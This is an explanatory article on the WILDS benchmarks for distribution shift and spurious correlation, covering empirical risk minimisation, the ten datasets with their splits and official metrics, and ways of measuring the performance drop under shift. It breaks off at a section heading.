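# The WILDS benchmarks for distribution shift and spurious correlation, and the use of pretrained featurisers on them

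## What distribution shift and spurious correlation are, and what WILDS collects

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is later used on. For example, a tumour detector trained on slides from three hospitals is used in a fourth, or a classifier trained mostly on satellite images of the Americas has to label images of Africa. Accuracy often falls as a result, sometimes by a lot. WILDS is a public benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arose in real applications. Each dataset has a fixed split into training data and shifted test data, so researchers can compare how well different models perform under the shift.

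### Ordinary training, and networks that come pretrained

A dataset can be treated as a sample from a probability distribution. A model learns from examples drawn from the training distribution and is evaluated on examples drawn from the test distribution. Most learning algorithms assume that these distributions are the same, and researchers usually make this true by pooling their data, shuffling it and splitting it into training and test sets. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that both sets had a similar mix of writers. This discarded information about what changes from one writer to the next. When a model is used at a new hospital, that hospital's patients have not been shuffled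 into its training set.

The ordinary way to train is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given $n$ examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a correct label $y_i$, and a loss $\ell$ that grows as a prediction gets worse, the algorithm looks for the model $f$ with the smallest average loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

This formula does not depend on where an example came from or why a prediction was right, so a model can learn to use any regularity in the training data that lowers the average.

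Most models in this field are neural networks with two parts. The featuriser (also called the backbone or encoder) turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers called features. The head, usually a single linear layer, turns the features into a prediction. The whole model is $f(x) = w(\Phi(x))$, where $\Phi$ is the featuriser and $w$ is the head. The split matters in practice because researchers seldom train the featuriser from scratch. They start with a network that has been pretrained on another dataset, usually a much larger one and often ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They then keep the featuriser and add a new head for their own task.

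Pretraining gives a network useful features, but it can also introduce biases from the pretraining data. *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization* (2026) tests a method on two WILDS datasets and trains its networks from scratch to avoid such biases, noting that many other works start from ImageNet weights. Two WILDS scores can therefore differ because of what the networks learnt before training on WILDS.

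### Two kinds of shift from one formula

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, describe every example as a triple $(x, y, d)$. The extra item $d$ is the domain, meaning the source the example came from: a particular hospital, camera, user or code repository. Each domain has its own fixed distribution $P_d$. Training and test data are both mixtures of these, with different weights:

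$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d \qquad\qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

The training domains are those with a positive training weight, $q_d^{\text{train}} > 0$, and the test domains are those with a positive test weight. (The preprint has a misprint here, and puts the test weight in both definitions.)

Let $R_d(f)$ be the average loss of model $f$ on domain $d$. With plenty of data, ERM minimises $\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} R_d(f)$, while the test loss is $\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} R_d(f)$. The two sums differ only in their weights, so the kind of shift depends on which weights are zero and which are just small.

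If the training and test domains do not overlap, the problem is domain generalisation. The test domains have zero weight in training, so ERM gets no direct signal about them. The problem is tractable only because the domains resemble each other, as one hospital's slides resemble another's. The usual goal is a low average error over the new domains.

In subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in training, but in a different proportion. ERM therefore gets some signal from each test domain, though it may be faint. Suppose 95% of the training data comes from a domain where the model errs 4% of the time, and 5% from a domain where it errs 40% of the time. The average error is only 5.8%, but it rises to 40% on a test set drawn entirely from the small domain. Because the test error is a weighted average of the domain errors, it cannot exceed the error on the worst domain, whatever the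 proportions. Researchers therefore usually score subpopulation shift by the worst domain.

Some problems fall between domain generalisation and subpopulation shift, since a test domain can appear in the training data but only very rarely. Some WILDS datasets deliberately combine the two settings. In the satellite-image task, the test images come from later years than the training images, which is domain generalisation over time. The score is the accuracy in the region of the world where the model is least accurate, which tests for subpopulation shift over regions.

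### Spurious features

A common reason models fail under either kind of shift is that they rely on a spurious feature, which is something in the input that predicts the label in the training data but predicts it less well, or not at all, in the test data. Arjovsky and colleagues retell the standard thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can classify nearly all of them correctly by separating green pictures from beige ones, but it then fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

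An invented example shows why ERM can learn a spurious correlation. The training data come from two camera traps, which photograph whatever animal walks past. One faces a meadow and has taken 90 photographs of deer and 10 of boar. The other stands in a forest and has taken 10 of deer and 90 of boar. A background rule predicts deer for meadow and boar for forest. A shape rule classifies the animal by its shape, but many of the pictures are dark or blurred, so it is right only 85% of the time, for either species and at any camera.

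| Test photographs | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures from the two known cameras, same mix of animals | 90% | 85% |
| Only the unusual cases: boar in the meadow, deer in the forest | 0% | 85% |
| A new camera in another meadow, with 20 deer and 80 boar | 20% | 85% |

The background rule performs best on the known cameras, and anyone who tested on shuffled data would choose it. The bottom row is domain generalisation and the middle row is subpopulation shift, if we treat each pairing of animal and background as a domain.

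On these numbers, a model that combines shape and background is no more accurate than one that uses background alone. In 100 meadow photographs, an average of 13.5 of the 90 deer and 8.5 of the 10 boar will look like boar. So even when an animal looks like a boar, "deer" is the better guess, and the most accurate classifier for these two cameras ignores the animal altogether. More photographs from the same cameras would not change that. If the shape rule were right 95% of the time, 4.5 deer and 9.5 boar would look like boar, and the best classifier would go by shape. The harm arises because the relevant feature is harder to read than the spurious one. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) makes the more general point that ERM favours a spurious attribute when it correlates strongly with the label and is relatively easy to learn.

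*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains both kinds of shift with examples. In a dataset of celebrity portraits with few blond men, models use "man" as evidence against blond hair, so they do badly on blond men. In the WILDS tumour dataset, models can similarly use traces of how a hospital stains its slides as evidence about whether a tumour is present, but these traces differ at other hospitals.

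The word "spurious" is used in different senses. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the moon. A model that predicted tides from brightness might still do reasonably well. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers to see how they used the term. The most common meaning, in 44% of the papers, was a correlation that fails to generalise to new data. Only 4% used a causal definition.

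The definition given above belongs with the 44%, and Bell and Wang point out that researchers who use it rarely say which new data they mean. No correlation holds under every conceivable distribution, so calling one spurious is meaningless without a named test set. A benchmark provides one, with fixed test domains that anyone can inspect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reserves the word "shortcut" for a model's use of a correlation, as distinct from the correlation's presence in the data. A dataset can contain many spurious correlations that a given model does not rely on.

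In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran a close version of the invented experiment with real camera traps in the American Southwest. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained network on photographs from ten locations, then tested it on photographs from other days at those locations and from nine new locations with different backgrounds. The error was 19.06% at the known locations and 41.04% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably does not explain the difference.

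Beery and colleagues then cropped each picture to a box around the animal, which removes most of the background, and trained again. Error fell to 8.14% at known locations and 19.56% at new ones. The gap roughly halved, from 22 to 11 percentage points, but the ratio of error at new locations to error at known ones rose slightly, from 2.2 to 2.4. Background clearly matters, but it can't be the only cause of the gap. A box still contains a little scenery, and light, viewing angle and camera type also change from place to place. The invented shape rule is a simplification because it works equally well everywhere. In real data the relevant features may themselves be harder to read at a new location, in which case a model can lose accuracy without relying on anything spurious.

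### Why another benchmark

Researchers already had datasets for studying distribution shift when WILDS appeared. Colored MNIST changes the colours of handwritten digits so that colour predicts the label in training but misleads the model at test time. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar damage to photographs. PACS tests whether a model trained on cartoons and other stylised pictures can recognise objects in photographs. Koh and colleagues rightly call such datasets useful. The experimenter knows exactly what changed, whereas the differences between two hospitals' data are rarely fully known.

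Success on synthetic shifts may not carry over to natural ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Some conditions were synthetic, such as added noise, and others used unaltered images collected by different people in different ways. Robustness to the synthetic changes often transferred little or not at all to the natural ones. Training on larger and more varied data was the main thing that helped, though not every time. The study covers only the recognition of everyday objects, so it cannot establish what happens with tissue slides or product reviews, but its results make it risky to assume that a method proven on recoloured digits will work in a clinic. Koh and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a method that improved robustness on a standard vision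 dataset consistently harmed it on satellite images.

WILDS had 23 authors, led by Pang Wei Koh and Shiori Sagawa of Stanford. The conference slides by David, Kundaje and colleagues, *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, list nine institutions, including Berkeley, Caltech, Microsoft Research, the French agricultural institute INRAE and the drug-discovery company Recursion. Several authors, including Sara Beery of the camera-trap study, had collected or worked with the original data. Sagawa (2020) announced the first version, with seven datasets, in *WILDS v1.0 Release* on 14 December 2020. The benchmark had ten datasets by the time the paper appeared at ICML in July 2021.

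### What a dataset needed to get in

Koh and colleagues set three conditions for including a dataset. The first is that the shift must make standard models perform substantially worse. This ruled out records of New York police stops, where the task was to predict whether a stopped pedestrian had a weapon. Accuracy differed widely between racial groups and between locations, but training specifically on the groups with the worst results did not reduce the differences, so the shift was not their cause. The team suspected noisier data, perhaps a product of biased policing. A day-to-night shift in driving images was also excluded, because it caused no substantial drop once the training set was varied enough. Because WILDS was limited to shifts that lower performance, it gives no estimate of how often shifts do so in practice.

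Koh and colleagues also require real-world relevance, which they assess separately for the data, the task with its metric, and the split. PACS contains real images, but few people would build a photo classifier from cartoons. Any sensible developer of a pedestrian detector would collect both daytime and night-time pictures, so a split that trains only on day and tests on night is also unlikely in practice. Testing on an unseen hospital is realistic, since medical models are trained at a few hospitals and then sold to others.

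The last condition, potential leverage, is that the problem must be solvable at least in principle. No model can generalise to an arbitrary shift, so each dataset has training data from several domains and records which domain each example came from. In the invented camera example, if the second meadow, with its 20 deer and 80 boar, is added to the training set, "meadow means deer" helps to get only 200 of 300 photographs right, while the shape rule gets 255. But a network that can tell the two meadows apart and memorises the most common animal at each camera gets 260, so a subtler shortcut still beats the shape rule. An algorithm that also receives $d$ during training can detect the problem by checking whether a feature predicts the label in the same way at every camera, a check that ERM does not make.

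WILDS 2.0, released in December 2021, adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets, for uses such as further pretraining (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021, *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*). It leaves the labelled data and metrics unchanged, so earlier scores remain comparable.

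## Choosing a dataset: the ten tasks, their splits and their scores

The ten WILDS datasets share a format and a software package but differ in most other ways. A domain can be a whole hospital in one dataset and a single Amazon reviewer in another, and the official metrics measure different kinds of error. Koh and colleagues chose the splits and metrics with specialists in each field. Most choices have a practical reason, which helps in interpreting the scores.

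| Dataset | Input | Label | Domain (training / validation / test) | Type of shift | Official metric | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | camera-trap photo | one of 182 classes: a species or "empty" | camera (243 / 32 / 48) | domain generalisation | macro F1 | 203,029 |
| Camelyon17 | patch of a lymph-node slide | tumour or not | hospital (3 / 1 / 1) | domain generalisation | average accuracy | 455,954 |
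| RxRx1 | microscope image of cells | one of 1,139 genetic treatments | experimental batch (33 / 4 / 14) | domain generalisation | average accuracy | 125,510 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | molecule, as a graph of atoms | results of 128 biochemical tests | scaffold, a cluster of similarly built molecules (44,930 / 31,361 / 43,793) | domain generalisation | average precision, averaged over tests | 437,929 |
| GlobalWheat | overhead photo of a wheat field | a box around each wheat head | imaging session (18 / 8 / 21) | domain generalisation | detection accuracy, averaged over sessions | 6,515 |
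| CivilComments | online comment | toxic or not | identity mentioned (the same eight throughout) | subpopulation shift | worst-group accuracy | 448,000 |
| FMoW | satellite image | one of 62 building or land uses | year (to 2012 / 2013–15 / from 2016) and region (the same five throughout) | both | worst-region accuracy | 141,696 |
| PovertyMap | satellite image | index of household assets | country (13–14 / 4–5 / 4–5), urban or rural | both | lower of the urban and rural correlations | 19,669 |
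| Amazon | product review | one to five stars | reviewer (1,252 / 1,334 / 1,334) | both | accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 539,502 |
| Py150 | Python source code | next token | code repository (5,477 / 261 / 2,471) | both | accuracy on class and method names | 150,000 files |

Researchers train on the first set of domains, tune on the second and report the score on the third. Most datasets also include held-out examples from the training domains, to show how the same model does on domains it has seen.

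Koh and colleagues randomly assigned iWildCam's cameras and Amazon's reviewers to the training, validation and test sets, so a test score estimates how a model would do on another camera or reviewer from the same pool. Other splits are deliberately harder. GlobalWheat's training images come from Europe, its validation images from Asia and Sudan, and its test images from North America and Australia. OGB-MolPCBA puts the most common scaffolds in the training set and the rarest in the test set, where each scaffold has only one molecule. PovertyMap has only 23 countries, so its score is an average over five versions of the split, each of which holds out different countries.

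Published counts for three of the datasets are inconsistent, so adding up the splits is safest. The overview in the original paper lists 523,846 images for FMoW, which is the size of the whole colour dataset it is based on. The WILDS splits add up to 141,696, matching the number Sagawa and colleagues give for version 2.0. For Amazon, the overview lists 2,586 reviewers and the main text lists 5,008 in the training set alone, but the splits contain 3,920 in total, which also matches version 2.0. Py150's splits add up to 8,209 repositories, although both papers give 8,421.

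### What the official scores count

Average accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is the official score for only Camelyon17 and RxRx1. Their classes are equal or nearly equal in size, so no class dominates the average. The RxRx1 average still hides that models do better on the cell type with the most training images than on the one with the fewest. Koh and colleagues considered the rarest type too small to score separately.

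In OGB-MolPCBA, only 1.4% of the biochemical test results are positive, so a model that always predicted "inactive" would be 98.6% accurate without identifying any active molecules. The official metric is instead average precision, which measures how well the model ranks active molecules above inactive ones. For each biochemical test, one sorts the molecules by the model's score, from highest to lowest, and at each active molecule records what share of the molecules up to and including that one are active. Average precision is the mean of these shares.

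GlobalWheat is a detection task. A predicted box is correct if its overlap with a true box makes up more than half of the area the two cover together. With $TP$ wheat heads found, $FN$ missed and $FP$ false boxes, the accuracy of an image is

$$\frac{TP}{TP + FN + FP}$$

Koh and colleagues average this within each imaging session and then across sessions, because some sessions have ten times as many images as others. Small sessions therefore count as much as large ones. One Australian session has only 16 images but makes up a twenty-first of the final average. Most of its images contain no wheat heads, and an empty image can only score 0% or 100%.

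The score for PovertyMap is the lower of two Pearson correlations between predicted and surveyed wealth, one for urban places and one for rural places. With ordinary training, a single correlation over all places is much higher (0.78 against 0.45), partly because towns are richer than villages and a model can raise it just by telling them apart. Correlation also ignores constant errors, which matters when comparing poverty between countries. A model that underestimated the wealth of every village in a country by the same amount would still score a perfect 1 there.

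The Amazon score is the tenth percentile of the model's accuracy on each test reviewer's reviews. Ordinary training gets 71.9% on average and 53.8% at the tenth percentile. Some spread is inevitable with 75 reviews per person, but Koh and colleagues calculate that if the model were equally good for everyone, chance alone would put the tenth percentile at 65.4%, so most of the disparity is real. The score doesn't measure how much worse the model does on reviewers below the tenth percentile, and in the original results its accuracy for one reviewer was only 12%.

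Py150 scores models only on class and method names, which make up just over a tenth of the test tokens. Developers mostly use code completion for these names, and an average over all tokens would mainly measure how well a model predicts brackets and keywords.

### iWildCam: rare animals and familiar backgrounds

The iWildCam cameras take a burst of photographs each time an animal or something else triggers them. Many test pictures are therefore near-duplicates, and the number per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494. About a third show no animal. An ecologist may label a whole burst with one animal, including frames taken after it has left, so some labels are wrong and even a perfect model would lose points.

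Koh and colleagues chose macro F1 because rare species are often the ones conservationists most need to count. For one class, let $TP$ be the photographs of it that the model finds, $FN$ those it misses, and $FP$ the photographs it wrongly assigns to the class. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Macro F1 is the unweighted mean of the per-class F1 scores over all classes present in the test set. Suppose that of 100 photographs, 70 are empty, 25 show deer and 5 show lynxes. Model A labels every empty frame and every deer correctly but labels all the lynxes as deer. Model B mislabels seven empty frames as deer, three deer as lynxes and one lynx as a deer.

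| | Photographs | A: correct | A: F1 | B: correct | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 70 | 70 | 100% | 63 | 94.7% |
| Deer | 25 | 25 | 90.9% | 22 | 80.0% |
| Lynx | 5 | 0 | 0% | 4 | 66.7% |
| Accuracy | | | 95% | | 89% |
| Macro F1 | | | 63.6% | | 80.5% |

The model that has never identified a lynx has the higher accuracy, while model B's macro F1 is 17 points higher. But macro F1 is also more sensitive to single predictions. If model B recognised its fifth lynx, its accuracy would rise by one point and its macro F1 by almost four. In the real test set, a handful of photographs of a rare species can change macro F1 in the same way.

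The two measures can also give conflicting results for the same model on real data. Koh and colleagues' ordinary model had a higher macro F1 on the validation cameras than on the test cameras (37.4 against 31.0), but a lower accuracy (62.7% against 71.6%). The validation cameras took fewer empty pictures, and the two sets do not contain the same species. So it is worth reporting both measures, and it is risky to attribute a difference in macro F1 between two sets of cameras to difficulty alone.

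The suspected spurious feature is the background, which hardly changes between pictures from a fixed camera. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* by cutting the animals out of training photographs and pasting them onto empty frames, so that a particular tree no longer went with a particular species. Macro F1 on unseen cameras rose from 30.2 to 34.7 when the new frame could come from any training camera, and to 36.5 when it came only from cameras that had also photographed that species.

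The second version did better because it roughly preserved the habitat. Pasting only within the same country gave almost the same result, 36.7. Habitat is a legitimate clue because an elephant is plausible in a Kenyan savanna but not in a Guatemalan forest, and many of the animals are too blurred or well hidden to identify from their appearance alone. A method that removed all background information would lose this clue.

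I think the evidence that relying on the background does harm is good but indirect. Pasting also makes the training pictures more varied, and it raised the score at familiar cameras too, from 46.5 to 50.2. But the score rose more at unseen cameras, and by more than the usual relation between the two scores predicts. This larger gain also fits Beery and colleagues' earlier finding that cropping to the animal narrows the gap without closing it.

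### Camelyon17: one unusual hospital

Camelyon17 consists of small square patches from 50 slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. A patch counts as tumour if pathologists marked at least one pixel in its centre as tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data and a fourth supplies the validation set. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth for the test set because its patches looked the most distinctive, so the score reflects performance on a hard case more than on an average new hospital. The 85,054 test patches come from only ten slides.

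Tumour and normal patches are equally common in every split. This makes average accuracy, the official score, easy to interpret but unrepresentative of clinical use, where most tissue is normal. A hypothetical model that correctly classified 90% of tumour patches and 90% of normal ones would score 90% whatever the proportion of tumour patches. On a balanced test set, 90% of the patches it flagged as tumour would contain tumour. If only one patch in a hundred contained tumour, that figure would fall to about 8%.

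Here the suspected spurious feature is the colour of the stain, which comes from two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin. Gao and colleagues plotted the colours of tumour and normal patches from the training hospitals and found enough difference for a simple colour threshold to help predict the label. When they randomly varied the strength of the dyes during training, accuracy at the test hospital reached 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best of the other methods they tested.

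That change alters colour but not the shape of the cells, so the large gain is strong evidence that networks trained on the unaltered patches depend on stain. Stain is the best established of the four suspected features discussed here. The hospitals also differ in their patients' cancer stage, which affects what tumour tissue looks like. Nearly half the patients at one training hospital had later-stage cancer, while most at the other two had earlier-stage cancer.

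How much the score depends on colour changes also varies with the featuriser. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a large network pretrained on images and text, and it scored 96.0% at the test hospital without colour changes and 97.1% with them. For this reason, Koh and colleagues keep one leaderboard for general methods trained from scratch without colour-specific techniques and another that allows pretrained networks and stain adjustments.

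### CivilComments: sixteen overlapping groups

The comments in CivilComments were responses to online articles. At least ten crowdworkers rated each comment for toxicity, and crowdworkers also marked which identities it mentions. The dataset has 16 groups, one of toxic and one of non-toxic comments for each of eight identities, based on the identities mentioned and not on the author's own. A comment that mentions Black women belongs to two groups, and a comment that mentions none of the eight identities belongs to no group.

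Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over the 16 groups. Koh and colleagues trained the model in the table with Group DRO, which gives more weight to whichever group currently has the higher loss. For this model, they used only two groups, toxic and non-toxic. The shares of toxic comments are calculated from the group sizes in the test set.

| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments | Share toxic | Accuracy, non-toxic | Accuracy, toxic |
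|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 12,092 | 2,203 | 15% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Female | 14,179 | 2,270 | 14% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 1,216 | 27% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 12,101 | 1,260 | 9% | 92.6% | 69.2% |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 1,627 | 23% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Other religions | 2,980 | 520 | 15% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Black | 3,335 | 1,537 | 32% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| White | 5,723 | 2,246 | 28% | 73.4% | 78.8% |

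The lowest of the 16 accuracies is 69.2%, for toxic comments that mention Christians. The official result for this model is slightly lower, at 69.1%, as expected when the minimum is taken in each training run before averaging. The model's average accuracy over all comments is 90.2%.

Koh and colleagues split the groups by label so that a model cannot make up for missed toxicity with correct answers on harmless comments. In the Christian row of the table, for example, accuracy on all comments, weighted by group size, is about 90%, the highest for any identity, because so few of them are toxic. That average would have hidden the low accuracy on toxic comments that mention Christians, the group that sets the official score.

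Worst-group accuracy depends on only one of the sixteen groups. If the model caught every toxic comment about Christians, its score would rise by less than three points, to the 72.0% for toxic comments about other religions. That second group has only 520 test comments, so its accuracy has a sampling standard error of about two points. The score also gives equal weight to missed toxic comments and wrongly flagged ones, and it does not cover combinations of identities, which are too rare to score reliably.

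The suspected spurious feature is the mention of an identity. Koh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which toxicity classifiers flagged harmless comments for this reason. Their own results fit this explanation, since accuracy on non-toxic comments falls almost steadily as the share of toxic comments about an identity rises, from 92.6% for comments that mention Christians to 72.2% for those that mention Black people. A model that treats "Black" as evidence of toxicity would produce this pattern. A model that relies on the rest of the comment could also produce it if harmless comments about some identities tend to quote slurs or discuss violence. To separate the two explanations, one would have to change only the identity mentioned in a comment.

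The worst-group score is also an imprecise measure of this bias. The lowest score in the table reflects toxic comments that the model missed, whereas the bias should mainly cause it to flag non-toxic comments as toxic. The ordinary model's low score is partly due to toxic comments being a minority of the data. Looking at the non-toxic column separately is a better way to study identity bias.

### FMoW: later years and the worst region

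In FMoW (Functional Map of the World), a model identifies what a building or piece of land is used for from satellite images. It trains on images from before 2013 and is tested on images of other places from 2016 onwards. The score is its accuracy in the worst of five regions, since an agency mapping the whole world should not have to accept poor results on one continent. Koh and colleagues' ordinary model scored lowest in Africa, at 32.3%, and between 55% and 59% in the other four regions.

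Like a worst-group score, a worst-region score reflects only the lowest result, so progress in Asia or Europe doesn't change it as long as Africa is lowest. Within each region the score is a plain average, so common categories dominate. African images contain far more single-unit homes and fewer recreational facilities than those from other regions. A model could gain several points by improving on single-unit homes alone, and this would be visible only in the accuracies for each category.

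The case that the models rely on regional appearance, such as what a school looks like in the Americas, is the weakest of the four. The same model was right on 69.1% of African images from the training years, a higher share than for Asia, Europe or the Americas. If regional appearance alone explained the model's errors in Africa, it should have caused them in those years too. A shortage of training images doesn't fully explain the errors either, because Oceania also has few and had the highest accuracy.

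Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa may have changed more over the period and that the different mix of categories may contribute. They found no sharp drop when a new satellite sensor came into use in 2014. All of this comes from comparing scores, without an experiment that alters regional cues and keeps the rest fixed. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark with controlled spurious correlations, adds that the FMoW test images are several years newer than the training images but do not reverse a correlation present in training.

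### Which dataset for which question

To find out whether a model will work on new sources in general, iWildCam is the best starting point among the image datasets. It has many cameras on both sides of a random split. The number of domains matters more here than the number of pictures, and Gao and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression. With $D$ training domains and $p$ features that vary between domains, where $D < p$, ordinary training has an expected extra error on new domains of at least

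$$C\left(1 - \frac{D}{p}\right)$$

where $C$ does not depend on $D$. The bound holds even with unlimited data from each domain. If $p$ were 100, three domains would leave 97% of $C$ in place and fifty would leave half. Real networks are not linear, but the result does suggest caution about drawing general lessons from Camelyon17, with its three training hospitals.

Camelyon17 is better suited to testing whether a method copes with a known nuisance such as stain. It is a poor choice for ranking strong pretrained featurisers, because only four points are left to gain over CLIP. iWildCam leaves more room for improvement, since the fine-tuned CLIP model reached a macro F1 of only 43.5, or 45.5 with pasted backgrounds.

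CivilComments suits research on known groups whose members also appear in the training data. Amazon is the closest match when the groups are individual people and too numerous to list. FMoW is the natural choice for models that have to keep working as the world changes, provided that the results include the score for every region and the average as well as the minimum. Py150 requires a check that the model was not pretrained on the test repositories. Koh and colleagues ruled this out for their own model, but a newer code model may well have been pretrained on them.

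Scores on other versions of a dataset don't show what is achievable on the WILDS version. In the original RxRx1 competition, the best entries were almost perfect on the same test batches where the WILDS baseline gets 29.9%. Those entries used larger images with more colour channels and labelled control samples from the test batches, and they exploited the fixed layout of the experiments.

None of the ten datasets is ideal for testing whether a method stops a model from using a spurious feature. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks contain no shift in spurious correlations that would harm a model. A method can then score well on them without stopping the model from using spurious features. The stain experiments suggest that Camelyon17 does contain such a shift, at least for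 networks without strong pretraining, but the objection is hard to answer for FMoW.

A harmful shift may also affect only part of a test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for subsets where models that do better on familiar data do worse on shifted data. Some of the subsets they found covered over half of the test set, even though models that did better on familiar data also did better on the shifted test set as a whole.

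A synthetic dataset is better for studying mechanism because the experimenter can set the strength of a correlation and reverse it at test time. Waterbirds, which places birds on land or water backgrounds, allows this for a two-class problem. *Spawrious* criticises Colored MNIST as too simple to resemble real backgrounds and aims for the same control with more complex images.

Researchers can also build the correlation into real data. *CIV-DG* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, subsamples Camelyon17 so that an added binary variable correlates with the hospital, and leaves the diagnoses unchanged. Three existing methods then scored about 92% on average but only 68–70% in the worst group. The official split and metric would not have revealed this weakness. However, the test is less realistic because no hospital produced that correlation, and a method that passes it must still be shown to help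 on the natural split.

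## Measuring how much the shift costs

Koh and colleagues' ordinary GlobalWheat detector scored 77.1% on new images from the European sessions it had trained on, and 51.2% on images from North America and Australia. The shift may not account for all of the 25.9-point difference, because the North American and Australian images may also be harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and tightly packed heads are difficult to tell apart even for a detector trained on such fields. The loss due to the shift is how much better the detector would have scored on the same test images if it had trained on images like them.

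Let $s(A \to B)$ be the score of a model trained on distribution $A$ and tested on distribution $B$. The usual gap between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) scores is then a sum of two differences:

$$s(\text{train} \to \text{train}) - s(\text{train} \to \text{test}) = \underbrace{s(\text{train} \to \text{train}) - s(\text{test} \to \text{test})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{s(\text{test} \to \text{test}) - s(\text{train} \to \text{test})}_{\text{cost of the shift}}$$

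The difference in difficulty can be negative. If the test domains are easier than the training domains, the usual gap understates the cost.

### Five ways to get an ID score

Koh and colleagues describe five comparisons, which differ in how well they control for difficulty and how much labelled data they need.

| Comparison | Model for the ID score trains on | ID score comes from | Controls for difficulty? | Data needed |
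|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | test domains only | test domains | yes | a full training set from the test domains |
| Mixed-to-test | training domains and some test-domain examples | test domains | yes | some spare test-domain examples |
| Train-to-train | training domains | held-out examples from the training domains | no | held-out training-domain examples |
| Average | training domains | all groups together, instead of the worst | no | nothing extra |
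| Random split | all domains, shuffled | all domains, shuffled | no | nothing extra |

Test-to-test measures exactly the performance drop defined above, but Koh and colleagues could not use it for any of the ten datasets, because most of the labelled data comes from the training domains. The practical substitute is mixed-to-test, in which the experimenter usually swaps some training examples for test-domain examples, keeping the training set the same size, and tests on the remaining test-domain examples. Because the model has to fit both kinds of data, it may do worse than one trained purely on the test domains, and the comparison may then understate the drop. A good result does show that a single model can handle both.

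Train-to-train takes the least compute, since it scores the same model twice. It is reasonable when there are many domains and the test domains were chosen at random, as with the cameras in iWildCam and the repositories in Py150. The average comparison applies the same idea to subpopulation shift. Koh and colleagues used a random split only for OGB-MolPCBA, to match earlier work on that dataset. Many molecules in that split's test set have scaffolds missing from the training set, so even the "ID" score includes some shift and the measured gap is probably too small.

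### The drops on the ten datasets

These are the original results for ordinary training (ERM), each with its official metric. All are percentages except the PovertyMap correlations.

| Dataset | Comparison | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| RxRx1 | mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
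| GlobalWheat | mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| CivilComments | average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| FMoW | mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap | mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Amazon | average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
| Py150 | train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

Only four of the ten gaps control for difficulty, and the metrics differ, so the table can't rank the shifts by severity. Even within a single dataset, the size of the drop depends on the metric. On iWildCam, macro F1 falls by 16 points from known to new cameras, while accuracy falls by only about four, from 75.7% to 71.6%.

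The two "average" rows need the most care to interpret. On Amazon, chance variation between reviewers, described in the previous section, accounts for 6.5 of the 18.1 points. The other 11.6 points are real differences between reviewers, but some people's ratings may be harder to predict from their text.

CivilComments has the largest gap, partly because of the make-up of its training data. When Koh and colleagues sampled toxic and non-toxic comments equally during training, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0% to 69.2%, while average accuracy fell only from 92.2% to 89.8%. The remaining gap of about 20 points is unexplained. Annotators may disagree more often about comments that mention certain identities, which would limit any model's accuracy on them. A test-to-test comparison could test this, but the groups are too small. For example, comments that mention Black people make up less than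 4% of the training data.

Koh and colleagues also tuned every model on the OOD validation set, including the models used for the ID scores, which makes the gaps slightly too small. The effect is largest on Camelyon17, where tuning on ID data gives an ID accuracy of 98.7% instead of 93.2%.

### What the controlled comparisons change

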